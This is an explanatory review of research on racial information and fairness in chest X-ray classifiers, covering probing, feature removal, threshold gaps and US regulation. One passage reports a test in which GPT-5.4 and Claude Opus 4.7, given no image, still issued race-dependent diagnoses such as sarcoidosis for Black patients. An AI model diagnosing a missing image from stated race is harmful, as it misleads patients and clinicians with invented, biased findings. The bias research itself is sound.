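*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compares three disease classifiers built on the same encoder, Rad-DINO. The simplest puts a prediction layer directly on the encoder's final summary of the image. The second adds a hidden layer. The third, attention pooling, uses features of individual image patches from four layers of the encoder and learns which patches matter for each disease. The researchers trained all three on images from Boston.

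| Classifier | Race: Asian / Black / White | Effusion | No Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction layer only | 0.88 / 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Hidden layer | 0.77 / 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| Attention pooling | 0.94 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The hidden layer made race harder to predict while slightly improving diagnosis, so classifiers can lose some racial information without becoming less accurate. Attention pooling predicted both disease and race best. Part of its advantage in predicting race may come from its probe, which could use racial cues from individual patches, while the other two probes received only a summary.

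The differences in disease AUROC between race groups did not consistently grow with how strongly race was encoded. Attention pooling reduced these differences for lung lesions but consistently increased them for pneumonia. Gupta and colleagues then applied attention pooling to different layers of the encoder, which allows a fairer comparison because the probe stays the same. Using only early layers gave the weakest encoding of race, at 0.86 to 0.88, but some of the largest differences between groups. A mix of early and late layers encoded race more strongly, at about 0.94, and also produced some of the largest differences.

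These results are evidence against using a probe to predict which classifier will be fair. They are weaker evidence on whether the classifiers use race, because the AUROC within each group doesn't detect a shift in scores caused by the group's base rate. Lotfinia and colleagues compared encoders by error rates at a fixed threshold, which can reveal such a shift.

### When the request states the patient's race

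An ordinary X-ray classifier can only infer race from pixels, but a model that also accepts text can read it in the request or the patient's record. Researchers can test the effect of stated race by changing only that word, so they don't have to define what the same X-ray would look like if the patient were of another race. A hospital can also remove the word more easily than it can remove information about race from the image. If changing the word changes a model's predictions, that is not evidence that the model uses race it has inferred from an X-ray.

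In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one image was attached when there was none. Vohra described the patient in words such as "I am a 32-year-old Black man" and asked for a diagnosis, which the models could leave blank. Vohra sent each version of the prompt to the models 100 times. The table shows the most common diagnosis for a chest X-ray and how often the model gave it.

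| Stated patient | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| No description | Pneumonia, 7% | None |
| White man, 32 | Collapsed lung, 54% | None |
| Black man, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 43% |
| White woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 53% | None |
| Black woman, 32 | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Sarcoidosis, 13% |
| White man, 65 | COPD, 41% | None |
| Black man, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | None |
| White woman, 65 | Hiatal hernia, 43% | None |
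| Black woman, 65 | Sarcoidosis, 34% | None |

Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, and COPD is chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Stated race clearly changed the answer, since it is the only difference between the rows for patients of the same age and sex. One of Claude's answers gave the diagnosis as "suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern." Race also affected whether GPT-5.4 gave any diagnosis. It gave one for 64% of requests from patients described as Black, 55% for White and 34% for "brown." Gemini almost always left the diagnosis blank.

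Sarcoidosis is more common among Black Americans, and without an image the model can only guess from disease rates. Vohra therefore does not try to separate bias from knowledge of those rates. Disease rates can explain the direction of the effect but hardly its size. Sarcoidosis is uncommon even among Black Americans, so a model guessing from accurate rates would more often choose pneumonia or a normal X-ray. Whatever the cause, the model should give no diagnosis when the image is missing.

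Stated race has had much less effect when the model also receives information about the disease. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (2026), Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues changed only the stated race and sex in 286 published quiz cases from all areas of radiology. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the medical history with either the images or a written description of them. Of 216 comparisons between race groups, ten showed a significant difference in accuracy, while chance alone would produce about 11 at a 5% significance level.

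Horiuchi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models are biased, and point out that accuracy was lower for Black patients in four of the ten significant differences. Six of the ten came from a single condition, in which the models saw images of patients described as female and received the simplest prompt. Only one would be expected by chance among that condition's 18 comparisons, but the comparisons overlap, so one unusually low or high result can produce several significant differences. The differences were also small. For example, GPT-5 was right for 48.4% of cases with a Black woman and 51.0% with a White woman.

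Stating a patient's race can change a model's diagnosis without changing its accuracy, if the model replaces one wrong diagnosis with another. When given images, the models were wrong in about half to three quarters of cases, so many diagnoses could have changed in this way.

Race can affect CheXzero's predictions through both the image and the sentences. Yang's team added patient characteristics to the sentences, as in "The Black patient has no lung opacity." The added word changes the probability only if it changes the similarities a and b by different amounts. Adding characteristics reduced differences between groups for lung opacity and No Finding but not for pneumonia.

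## Removing race from the features and measuring what the diagnosis loses

If a classifier uses the racial information in its features to make diagnoses, removing that information should change them. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) describes this kind of test for language models, which removes a property from the model's features and measures how much worse the model does its main task. Kim and colleagues ran a similar test on chest X-ray models and found that removing race barely worsened the diagnoses, although the features had encoded race strongly.

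### Subtracting an attribute

The study used 230,697 frontal images of 60,518 Boston patients and covered ten findings and 24 patient attributes: age, sex, BMI, race and 20 medical conditions taken from hospital diagnosis codes. The features came from six frozen encoders, four of them trained on everyday photographs. For race, the researchers compared only Black and White patients, which left 182,084 images, 19.6% of them from Black patients. They left out the No Finding label, so the results don't bear directly on the 2021 underdiagnosis dispute.

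For each combination of attribute, encoder and finding, they followed four steps:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts every feature from the attribute a.
2. Subtract the predicted part from the features: x̃ = x − x̂(a).
3. Train a new prediction layer for the finding on what remains.
4. Calculate the loss: dependence = AUROC(x) − AUROC(x̃).

With only two race groups, the regression essentially predicts each group's average features. Suppose two features average 2 and 4 for White patients and 4 and 2 for Black patients. A prediction layer with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 gives average scores of 5 and 7. Subtracting each group's average from its patients' features makes both features average 0 in both groups, so any weighted sum of them has the same average in each group.

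### Heart failure mattered more than race

The table shows the average loss over all encoders and findings. The odds ratio is the factor by which the attribute multiplies the odds of a finding, averaged over the ten findings regardless of direction. It is calculated from the study's mean log odds ratios.

| Attribute removed | Encoding (AUROC) | Average odds ratio | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
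| Heart failure | 0.774 | 1.47 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 1.41 | 0.015 |
| Age | not comparable | 1.25 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 1.42 | 0.011 |
| Anemia | 0.672 | 1.33 | 0.009 |
| Race | 0.830 | 1.27 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 1.10 | below 0.001 |

Race ranked 14th of the 24 attributes, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.0010 to 0.0020. Kim and colleagues analyzed CheXzero separately because it was trained on images from Boston. Removing race lowered its performance by 0.0013.

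The odds ratio explained 50.6% of the variation in the loss across the 1,440 combinations, while encoding strength added less than one percentage point. This makes sense because a prediction layer gains nothing from an attribute unrelated to the finding, however strongly the features encode it. The loss was about 0.02 greater at an odds ratio of 2 than at 1. The attributes ranked in nearly the same order for every encoder. But the odds ratio did not reliably predict the size of the loss for a new finding. When the researchers predicted each finding's losses from the other nine findings, it did worse than a constant guess for four of the ten.

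Race fits this explanation less well. Its average odds ratio is about the same as age's, but removing age reduced diagnostic performance eight times as much as removing race. Part of the difference comes from how the study measures age, because the odds ratio compares the older half of patients with the younger half, while the subtraction removes the whole linear trend. Kim and colleagues add that race's links to the findings are largely due to other medical conditions. If White patients have more effusions because more of them have heart failure, a classifier that detects an enlarged heart gains little from also using race.

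### Why the race gap hardly moved

Kim and colleagues then checked whether removing race made the classifiers perform more equally across racial groups. They measured the race gap as the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among four groups: White, Black, Asian and Other.

| Removed from the features | Average race gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.071 |
| Race | 0.070 |
| Heart failure and atrial fibrillation | 0.079 |
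| All three | 0.079 |

They conclude that the gap does not come from a racial signal that a linear method can remove. They think it more likely reflects differences across groups in how findings look and how common they are. They attribute the wider gap after removing the heart conditions to the loss of useful signs, which harmed the classifier more in some groups than others.

The result for race says less than it seems to, because the method almost guarantees it. Let m be the average features of the patient's race group. With the weights w held fixed, the new score is

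w · (x − m) = s − w · m

Every patient in a group has the same m, so all their scores move by the same amount and the AUROC within the group doesn't change. The gap can change only because the researchers retrain the weights. A classifier could miss far more disease in Black patients because of race, and the gap in this test would still be stable. Removing heart failure can itself change the AUROC within a group, because some patients in each race group have it and others don't.

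The comparison between encoders has the same weakness. DINOv2 tied for the highest dependence on race, 0.0018, but had the smallest race gap, 0.056. If dependence mostly shifts the predictions for whole groups, there is no reason to expect it to track a gap in AUROC. Some of the gap is also due to chance, since the best and worst of four groups will always differ a little. Averaged over findings, the four groups' AUROCs ranged from 0.752 to 0.767.

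### A small loss of AUROC can hide a large shift

A shift between groups does affect the overall AUROC, because some of the image pairs it compares include one Black and one White patient. But only about three in ten pairs here are mixed, and using race as a base rate orders some of them correctly and others incorrectly.

This changes the AUROC very little, as the next table shows. The table extends the earlier calculation for effusions in Boston, with an AUROC of 0.90 within each group and a threshold that detects 70% of White patients' effusions.

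| How the model treats race | Overall AUROC | Black patients: sensitivity | Black patients: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it fully as a base rate | 0.902 | 55% | 5% |
| Gives the same score for the same signs | 0.900 | 70% | 10% |
| Gives both groups the same average score | 0.897 | 76% | 14% |

The subtraction moves a model to the last row. If the model started in the first row, the share of effusions it detects in Black patients would rise by 21 percentage points, and its AUROC would fall by only 0.005.

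Effusion has an unusually strong link to race. For a finding with the average odds ratio for race, 1.27, and an AUROC of 0.76, the same calculation gives a loss of about 0.0015 if half of White patients have the finding. Kim and colleagues measured the same loss, though the close match is partly luck because it depends on the assumed prevalence. Still, classifiers that made full use of race would be expected to lose about this much when it was removed, so the measured loss is poor evidence that these classifiers ignored race.

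Kim and colleagues got the same ranking of attributes with a second measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which scores yes-or-no predictions. Like the first measure, it pools all patients, so it can miss opposite changes in different groups. AUROC and error rates often give different results for race. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant race difference in AUROC in any of 299 models, but many of the models had false positive rates that differed by race.

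In an earlier study, *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023) subtracted age, sex and race together from the features of three models, including Google's. With Google's features, Black patients' effusion scores in Boston were 0.69 lower than those of White patients of the same age and sex, which halves the predicted odds of an effusion. The subtraction removed this difference and lowered the AUROC for effusion by only about 0.01. Yet sensitivity across all patients fell from 61% to 49%, a drop that would matter in a clinic but barely showed in the AUROC.

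The difference of 0.69 does not show that the model used race. Effusion labels are less common among Black patients in Boston, so a classifier that detected only fluid would also give them lower scores on average. The estimate is based on 45 Black patients, and two other models showed a difference of about 0.28 on the same images. At Stanford the difference was about 0.07.

### Racial information that survives the subtraction

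The subtraction removes only information that a weighted sum of the features can detect. Afterward, a small neural network trained as a probe still predicted race with an AUROC of 0.91 and sex with 0.97. A disease classifier with a hidden layer could in principle use that remaining information, though the linear layers in this study could not.

The 0.91 is odd because it is higher than the 0.83 that linear probes reached before the subtraction. A neural network is a stronger probe, which may explain the increase. But the subtraction may also have added racial information, since it shifts each patient's features by an amount that depends on recorded race. For example, if a feature can never fall below zero, and the method subtracts 0.3 from White patients' values and 0.1 from Black patients', then only a White patient can have a result of −0.2.

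LEACE, another linear method, avoids this problem because it applies the same formula to every image and doesn't need the patient's race. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, used it on Stanford images and then trained a similar neural probe. The AUROC for race fell from 0.68 to 0.59 with one encoder and from 0.80 to 0.67 with another. Some racial information remained there too, but much less than an AUROC of 0.91 would indicate.

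Deleting features would not work better. In *Persistent Demographic Information in X-ray Foundation Embeddings* (Santos, Marzullo and colleagues, 2025), dropping up to half of the most informative features barely affected predictions of ethnicity, age, sex or insurance. The information is spread over many redundant features.

Kim and colleagues therefore repeated their test with a nonlinear method for five attributes: heart failure, atrial fibrillation, age, race and sex. The method computes many nonlinear functions of the features. It then trains a probe to predict the attribute, deletes the direction the probe relies on, and repeats. Because deleting any direction can make the diagnosis less accurate, the researchers also deleted random directions for comparison.

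The ranking of the five attributes did not change, and race and sex still had the smallest effects. But those effects were about a fifth the size of heart failure's, whereas race's had been only a twelfth in the linear test, so the linear test may have missed some dependence on race. The nonlinear method also left some demographic information in the features, and its results still measure losses of overall performance, which cannot reveal shifts between groups.

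These results apply to frozen encoders. A hospital that retrains the encoder on its own images could end up with features that use race differently. Kim and colleagues adapted one encoder this way and found that its features became concentrated in far fewer independent directions, but did not repeat the race test on it. Sun, Li and Sun (2026), in *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a model to reduce the traces of age, sex and ethnicity in its disease features. Their measure of those traces fell by 59%, with a slight loss of average AUROC. That agrees with the small losses in frozen models, but it cannot isolate the effect of removing race.

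### Removing an attribute also removes signs of disease

The test can err in the other direction as well. In a simple case, where an attribute changes the features by the same amount in sick and healthy patients, the difference that the method subtracts has two parts:

average difference = difference at the same diagnosis + difference in prevalence × difference between sick and healthy

Patients with heart failure have more effusions, so the average difference between patients with and without heart failure partly reflects how fluid looks on an X-ray. Subtracting that difference also removes some of the evidence for an effusion. The loss of 0.018 for heart failure may therefore overstate how much the classifiers relied on heart failure itself.

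Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed a related problem in text models. Their proof covers removal methods that rely on a trained probe. Such a probe can pick up features of the main task, so removing what it finds can harm a classifier that never used the attribute. They warn against treating the resulting drop in performance as proof that the classifier used the attribute.

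In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that when an attribute and a diagnosis are associated, and the features still predict the diagnosis linearly, a method that makes the groups' average features equal across the whole population must leave a difference between groups among patients with the same diagnosis. They demonstrated this with chest tubes in 19,237 X-rays from New Zealand. A collapsed lung was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. After LEACE, the features still predicted whether an image showed a tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

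The alternative from He and colleagues removes the attribute's differences separately among patients with and without the disease, as one of the adversarial methods in the comparison of 3,456 models did. Their method recovered most of the accuracy that a linear classifier had lost with LEACE. They did not test it on race, which is much more weakly linked to most findings than tubes are to collapsed lungs.

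Correlations with other conditions also make the result for race harder to interpret. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age one at a time produced losses totaling 0.045, but removing them together produced a loss of only 0.026, because much of the information about them in the features overlaps. Race shares information with these conditions too. A classifier that responds only to an enlarged heart will give different average scores to groups with different rates of heart disease, and subtracting race removes that difference along with any direct use of race. Kim and colleagues therefore call their measure an association and do not claim that it shows what causes a prediction.

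### A limited check at Stanford, and a study of privacy

Kim and colleagues repeated the race test on CheXpert Plus. Removing race again barely reduced diagnostic performance, and a race gap remained. This shows that the result is not limited to Boston, but the repeat uses the same measures, so it would miss the same problems. The Stanford data also have no diagnosis codes for conditions such as heart failure, so the researchers could not check whether odds ratios predict the losses there.

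Askari and Golnari mainly studied privacy, asking whether an attacker could tell that a particular patient's X-rays had been used to train a classifier. On images from Stanford and the NIH, they trained sets of 200 classifiers, each on a random half of the patients, and compared each patient's scores from classifiers trained with and without that patient. In the Stanford data, how strongly the features encoded a patient's race, sex or age had essentially no relation to how easily that patient could be identified as part of the training data. Removing the three attributes from the features with LEACE did not make patients harder to identify either. These results do not show whether a diagnosis uses race.

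A secondary result compares diagnostic error rates at a threshold. At Stanford, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for Black than for White patients, and after the removal this gap fell from 9.5 to 4.4 percentage points with the BiomedCLIP encoder and from 10.6 to 9.6 points with RAD-DINO. The BiomedCLIP drop is large, but its confidence interval includes zero, and the test set of 3,000 patients probably included only about 150 Black patients. Askari and Golnari removed age and sex at the same time, so even a reliable drop could have come from removing age. The underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 also fell with BiomedCLIP, from 16.7 to 5.4 points.

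## Differences between race groups at a shared decision threshold

Removing race from a model's features barely changes its AUROC. But the AUROC within a group stays the same when all of that group's scores shift together, while error rates at a fixed threshold can change. Lotfinia and colleagues compared both measures across race groups for 416 chest X-ray models. Within each hospital, they found many significant differences in false positive rates and none in AUROC. They suggest that hospitals that find a race gap should check the decision threshold before retraining the model.

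### How a shift in scores changes the errors

Suppose a model's scores for one group of patients follow two bell curves, one centered on 0 for images without a disease and one centered on 1.5 for images with it, each with a standard deviation of 1. In a second group, every score is 0.3 higher. The model classifies an image from either group as positive if its score is at least 1.0.

| | First group | Second group |
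|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 16% | 24% |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 79% |

The AUROC is the same in both groups because it depends only on the distance between the two curves, which is 1.5 in each. But a threshold of 1.0 in the second group has the same effect as a threshold of 0.7 in the first, so the second group has more false alarms and fewer missed cases.

If the model ranked another group's images less well, with curves centered on 0 and 1.2, that group's AUROC would be 0.80. At the same threshold, it would have the first group's false positive rate of 16%, but a sensitivity of only 58%. No threshold could give this group both a 16% false positive rate and 69% sensitivity, so closing the gap would take a better model.

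### Results in Boston and at Stanford

Lotfinia and colleagues' main analysis covers 117 models, one for each combination of nine public encoders and 13 findings. They trained the prediction layers on images from several datasets combined, and set each model's threshold so that the model detected 80% of the positive images in a validation set. They then measured the gap between the race groups with the highest and lowest values. They compared White, Black, Asian and Hispanic patients in Boston, and White, Black and Asian patients at Stanford.

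| Median over 117 models | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in false positive rate | 11.8 points | 5.9 points |
| Same, expected by chance | 3.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Models with a significant gap | 107 | 54 |
| Gap in AUROC | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Same, expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant gap | 0 | 0 |

In the typical Boston comparison, the false-positive rate was 12 percentage points higher in the group with the highest rate than in the group with the lowest. The 13 labels don't include No Finding, so a false positive here means the classifier predicted a finding that was absent, not that it classified a sick patient as healthy.

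Groups with fewer false alarms often had more missed disease. In 60 of the Boston models, the same group had both the lowest false positive rate and the lowest sensitivity, compared with about 29 expected if the two were unrelated. Hispanic patients most often had the lowest values. At Stanford, Black patients most often had the lowest values, but the pattern was weaker, occurring in 48 models compared with 39 expected.

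The clearest example comes from Boston patients under 40, among whom the median false positive rate was 13% for Hispanic patients and 28% for White patients. Median sensitivity was 50% for Hispanic patients and 70% for White patients. If the scores follow bell curves like those above, a shift of about half a standard deviation between the two groups' scores would explain both differences. These are medians over models for many findings, so they may not describe any single model.

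A shift in scores should also produce gaps in sensitivity, but none was significant within either hospital. This may be because few images show any given finding, which makes sensitivity harder to measure than the false positive rate. The results are consistent with such a shift, but they do not rule out differences in ranking as well.

### Why chance alone produces a gap

The gap between the best and worst group cannot be negative, so sampling error pushes it above zero even when the model performs equally well on every group. In that case, if each group's result has a standard error of σ, the expected gap is about 1.13σ for two groups, 1.69σ for three and 2.06σ for four. With four groups and a standard error of 0.02, the average AUROC gap would be about 0.04.

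To estimate the gap that chance alone would produce in real data, Lotfinia and colleagues resampled the patients with replacement 1,000 times. Each time, they subtracted each group's original result from its new one, which removes any real difference between groups and leaves only sampling error. They counted a gap as significant if it was larger than nearly all of these chance gaps, after correcting for the number of models.

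They resampled patients instead of images because repeated X-rays of one person resemble each other. To see how much this matters, they shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still gave p < 0.05 for 52% of gaps in false positive rate and 13% of gaps in AUROC. Resampling patients reduced these shares to 5% and 6%.

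This stricter test can easily miss a moderate difference in AUROC. In the typical Boston comparison, a gap had to exceed 0.082 to reach p < 0.05, even before the correction for multiple tests. If a model had an AUROC of 0.85 for White patients and 0.79 for Hispanic patients, the test would usually find no significant difference.

The researchers also tested the method on known differences, which they created by adding random noise at two levels to one group's scores. Based on the size of the noise, a model with an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.77 in that group with the weaker noise and about 0.72 with the stronger noise. The test detected the weaker noise 25% of the time and the stronger noise 64% of the time. These detection rates are for patients from both hospitals combined, before the correction, so the test would miss even more within one hospital.

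Large differences are still detectable, since the AUROC differed significantly between age groups within hospitals in 64 of the 117 models. A very large race gap in AUROC is therefore unlikely, but gaps of several hundredths remain possible. Lotfinia and colleagues acknowledge that a nonsignificant difference is not evidence of equal performance.

### Comparing patients with the same view and age

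Race groups also differ in X-ray view and age, which could shift their scores. The researchers therefore measured the gaps within each view and age band and averaged them. The gap in false positive rate was significant in 114 models before this adjustment, 102 with view held constant, 103 with age held constant, and 88 with both held constant.

Holding age constant reduced the number of models with a significant gap between insurance groups from 116 to 18. Medicare patients are much older than those with Medicaid or private insurance, but age may not explain the whole drop, because holding it constant also makes the groups smaller and any gap harder to detect. The race gaps remained in 103 models under the same procedure, so broad differences in age cannot explain most of them.

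The corresponding AUROC results say little. None was significant, but with view and age both held constant, a typical gap had to exceed 0.143.

The remaining gaps in false positive rate could still arise without the models using race, if the race groups have different mixes of illnesses and the models produce more false positives on images that show a disease other than the one being predicted.

### Balanced data, edited reports and a random encoder

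Lotfinia and colleagues built another 299 models to test whether the gaps come from the encoder's training. They trained 22 encoders on Boston X-rays, starting from networks already trained on general images. They trained some on all 180,300 training images and others on a subset with 5,576 images from each of five race categories. For some of the encoders that learned from reports, they removed race words, sex words and ages written in digits from the text, or added a sentence stating the patient's race, sex and age band. They also included one untrained encoder with random weights.

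None of the 299 models had a significant race gap in AUROC within either hospital. The table shows the gaps in false positive rate, averaged over the two hospitals.

| Encoder | Models with a significant gap | Median gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public encoders | 114 of 117 | 9.2 points |
| All Boston training images | 146 of 156 | 8.9 points |
| Race-balanced images | 75 of 78 | 9.6 points |
| Reports without demographic words | 25 of 26 | 9.2 points |
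| Reports stating race, sex and age | 26 of 26 | 10.2 points |
| Random weights | 13 of 13 | 9.3 points |

Balancing the encoder's training images did not help, but the researchers did not balance the images used to train the prediction layers, so those layers could still learn that a finding is more common in one race group. The experiment did not test whether balancing the training images for the whole model would help.

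Although the medians were similar, the choice of encoder also affected the race gap. The researchers paired encoders that learned from reports with encoders that learned in another way and compared them on all test patients. The race gap differed significantly in 54 pairs, and the encoder that learned from reports had the smaller gap in 51 of them. Learning from reports also gave a higher AUROC, so greater accuracy may limit these gaps.

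The random encoder shows that a gap can arise even if the encoder has learned nothing about race or disease. The prediction may still depend on race, because even random features carry some information about it. In the Stanford and Boston probes of Glocker and colleagues, features from a network with random weights predicted race with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.75. A prediction layer can use that signal if race helps to predict the labels.

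Race is more useful for a weak classifier. For a finding whose odds are 1.27 times as high in one group, the earlier formula for full use of race gives a shift of 0.16 standard deviations if the AUROC is 0.85, but 0.44 if it is 0.65. Random features reveal race only partly, so the actual shift would be smaller. They also carry crude information about view, build and brightness, which could produce the gap in false positive rates without any use of race. Removing race from the random features and remeasuring those rates would help to separate these explanations, but the study did not test any way of removing the gaps.

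### Why other studies report gaps in AUROC

Combining patients from different hospitals can make a race gap appear. Lotfinia and colleagues found a significant AUROC gap in 40 of the 117 models when they tested all patients together, but in none when they tested each hospital separately. All the Hispanic patients and three quarters of the Black patients in the test came from Boston, while three quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford. If a model ranked everyone's images better in Boston, Hispanic patients would appear to get better results than Asian patients.

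However, the combined test also includes more patients, which makes real gaps easier to detect. The median AUROC gap was almost the same for all patients (0.059) as for Boston alone (0.060), but the gap expected by chance was smaller for all patients (0.035) than for Boston (0.046). Some of the 40 significant results could therefore reflect real differences in ranking that the separate tests missed.

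Studies that report a gap between the best and worst group without comparing it with chance are also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues' average AUROC gap of about 0.07 in Boston is larger than the 0.046 that chance would produce here, but smaller than the 0.082 needed for significance. The comparison is rough because their test patients and race groups differed from those used here.

Smaller differences are also compatible with the new results. For effusion, Glocker and colleagues found AUROC gaps of 0.02 among three race groups at each hospital. Lotfinia and colleagues calculate that chance would produce a gap about half that size, and neither gap was significant in their reanalysis. A real difference of 0.02 would be far too small for their own test to detect reliably.

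That reanalysis covered nine published studies of various kinds of medical images. Only one of 34 gaps in AUROC was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate. This contrast has limited relevance to race in chest X-rays because 20 of the 34 AUROC gaps concern age and sex in one CT study. The gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate are more relevant. Of 21 such gaps in chest X-ray studies, 16 remained significant after an adjustment for repeated images of the same patients.

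### Separate thresholds for each race group

If one group's scores are higher by a constant amount, a separate threshold for that group makes both error rates equal across the groups. In the example at the start, raising the second group's threshold from 1.0 to 1.3 gives it the same false positive rate and sensitivity as the first group, without retraining the model. Lotfinia and colleagues cite a 2016 method by Hardt, Price and Srebro for choosing such thresholds, but did not test it on their models.

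Adjusting one group's threshold cannot equalize both error rates if the model also ranks that group's images less accurately. For the group with an AUROC of 0.80, lowering the threshold to 0.7 would raise sensitivity from 58% to 69%, but also raise the false positive rate from 16% to 24%. The hospital would have to choose whether to equalize sensitivity or the false positive rate.

It also assumes that the labels are equally accurate in every group. Suppose a model has a true sensitivity of 69% and a true false positive rate of 16% in both Black and White patients. Of 1,000 Black patients, 270 have an effusion, but reports omit 108 of those effusions at random. An audit would count each omitted effusion that the model detects as a false positive, so the measured false positive rate for Black patients would rise to 23%. If a hospital raised the threshold for Black patients to bring the measured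 rate back to 16%, the model's true sensitivity would fall from 69% to 58% for them but stay at 69% for White patients.

When prevalence differs between race groups, a shared threshold can also lead to different decisions for patients with the same signs. If a model uses race to set the base rate for effusion in Boston, signs that raise a White patient's probability to 50% raise a Black patient's to only 34%. Separate thresholds of 50% for White patients and 34% for Black patients would lead to the same decision for the same signs. But the hospital would then follow up a Black patient with a predicted risk of 40% and not a White patient with a predicted risk of 45%.

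The lower threshold is justified if effusion labels are less common among Black patients only because of who gets an X-ray or what reports omit. But if effusions are actually rarer among comparable Black patients, the lower threshold means that some follow-up goes to people who need it less.

The hospital would also need enough local cases from each group to set the thresholds, and might have to reset them when its patients, equipment or model change.

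Finally, separate thresholds for each race would make race part of the diagnosis. Software would have to look up each patient's recorded race, and two patients with the same score could get different decisions. A patient whose race was recorded incorrectly would get the wrong threshold, and patients with no recorded race or several would need a separate rule. Separate thresholds for each X-ray view don't require the patient's race. In one model trained on Boston images, they reduced the race gap in sensitivity from 7.7 to 4.2 percentage points, according to figures Lotfinia and colleagues compiled from Lotter's study.

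### The US rule on decision support tools

In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits race discrimination in health programs that receive federal funding. A 2024 regulation applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools," which include any automated tool that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions. An X-ray classifier fits that definition. The provision, § 92.210, was still in force on July 16, 2026, according to eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), the government's online version of the regulation.

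It forbids hospitals from discriminating through such tools. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. The text does not ban race as an input.

In October 2025, a federal court struck down only the parts of the 2024 regulation on gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, and § 92.210 is not among them. In June 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced that it would continue to enforce the protections against race discrimination.

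The following month, HHS changed its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act to end liability for disparate impact. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one race group more than another, even if nobody intended to discriminate. HHS will now consider statistical disparities only as evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, notes that the change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on race discrimination and its enforcement procedures from Title VI, so it is uncertain whether a hospital could be liable under § 92.210 for unintended differences in error rates.

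A classifier with one threshold for everyone does not take recorded race as an input, even if it infers race from the image. The general ban on discrimination covers it, but the duty to identify tools that measure race may not apply. A separate threshold for each race group would almost certainly trigger that duty, because the software would use recorded race directly.

They would also deliberately treat patients differently by race, which invites a claim of intentional discrimination. A hospital could answer that the thresholds equalize errors, but the 2026 change removed a provision that might have supported this defense. According to LeadingAge, the old Title VI rules allowed special consideration of race to make a program's benefits more available to groups it was not adequately serving.
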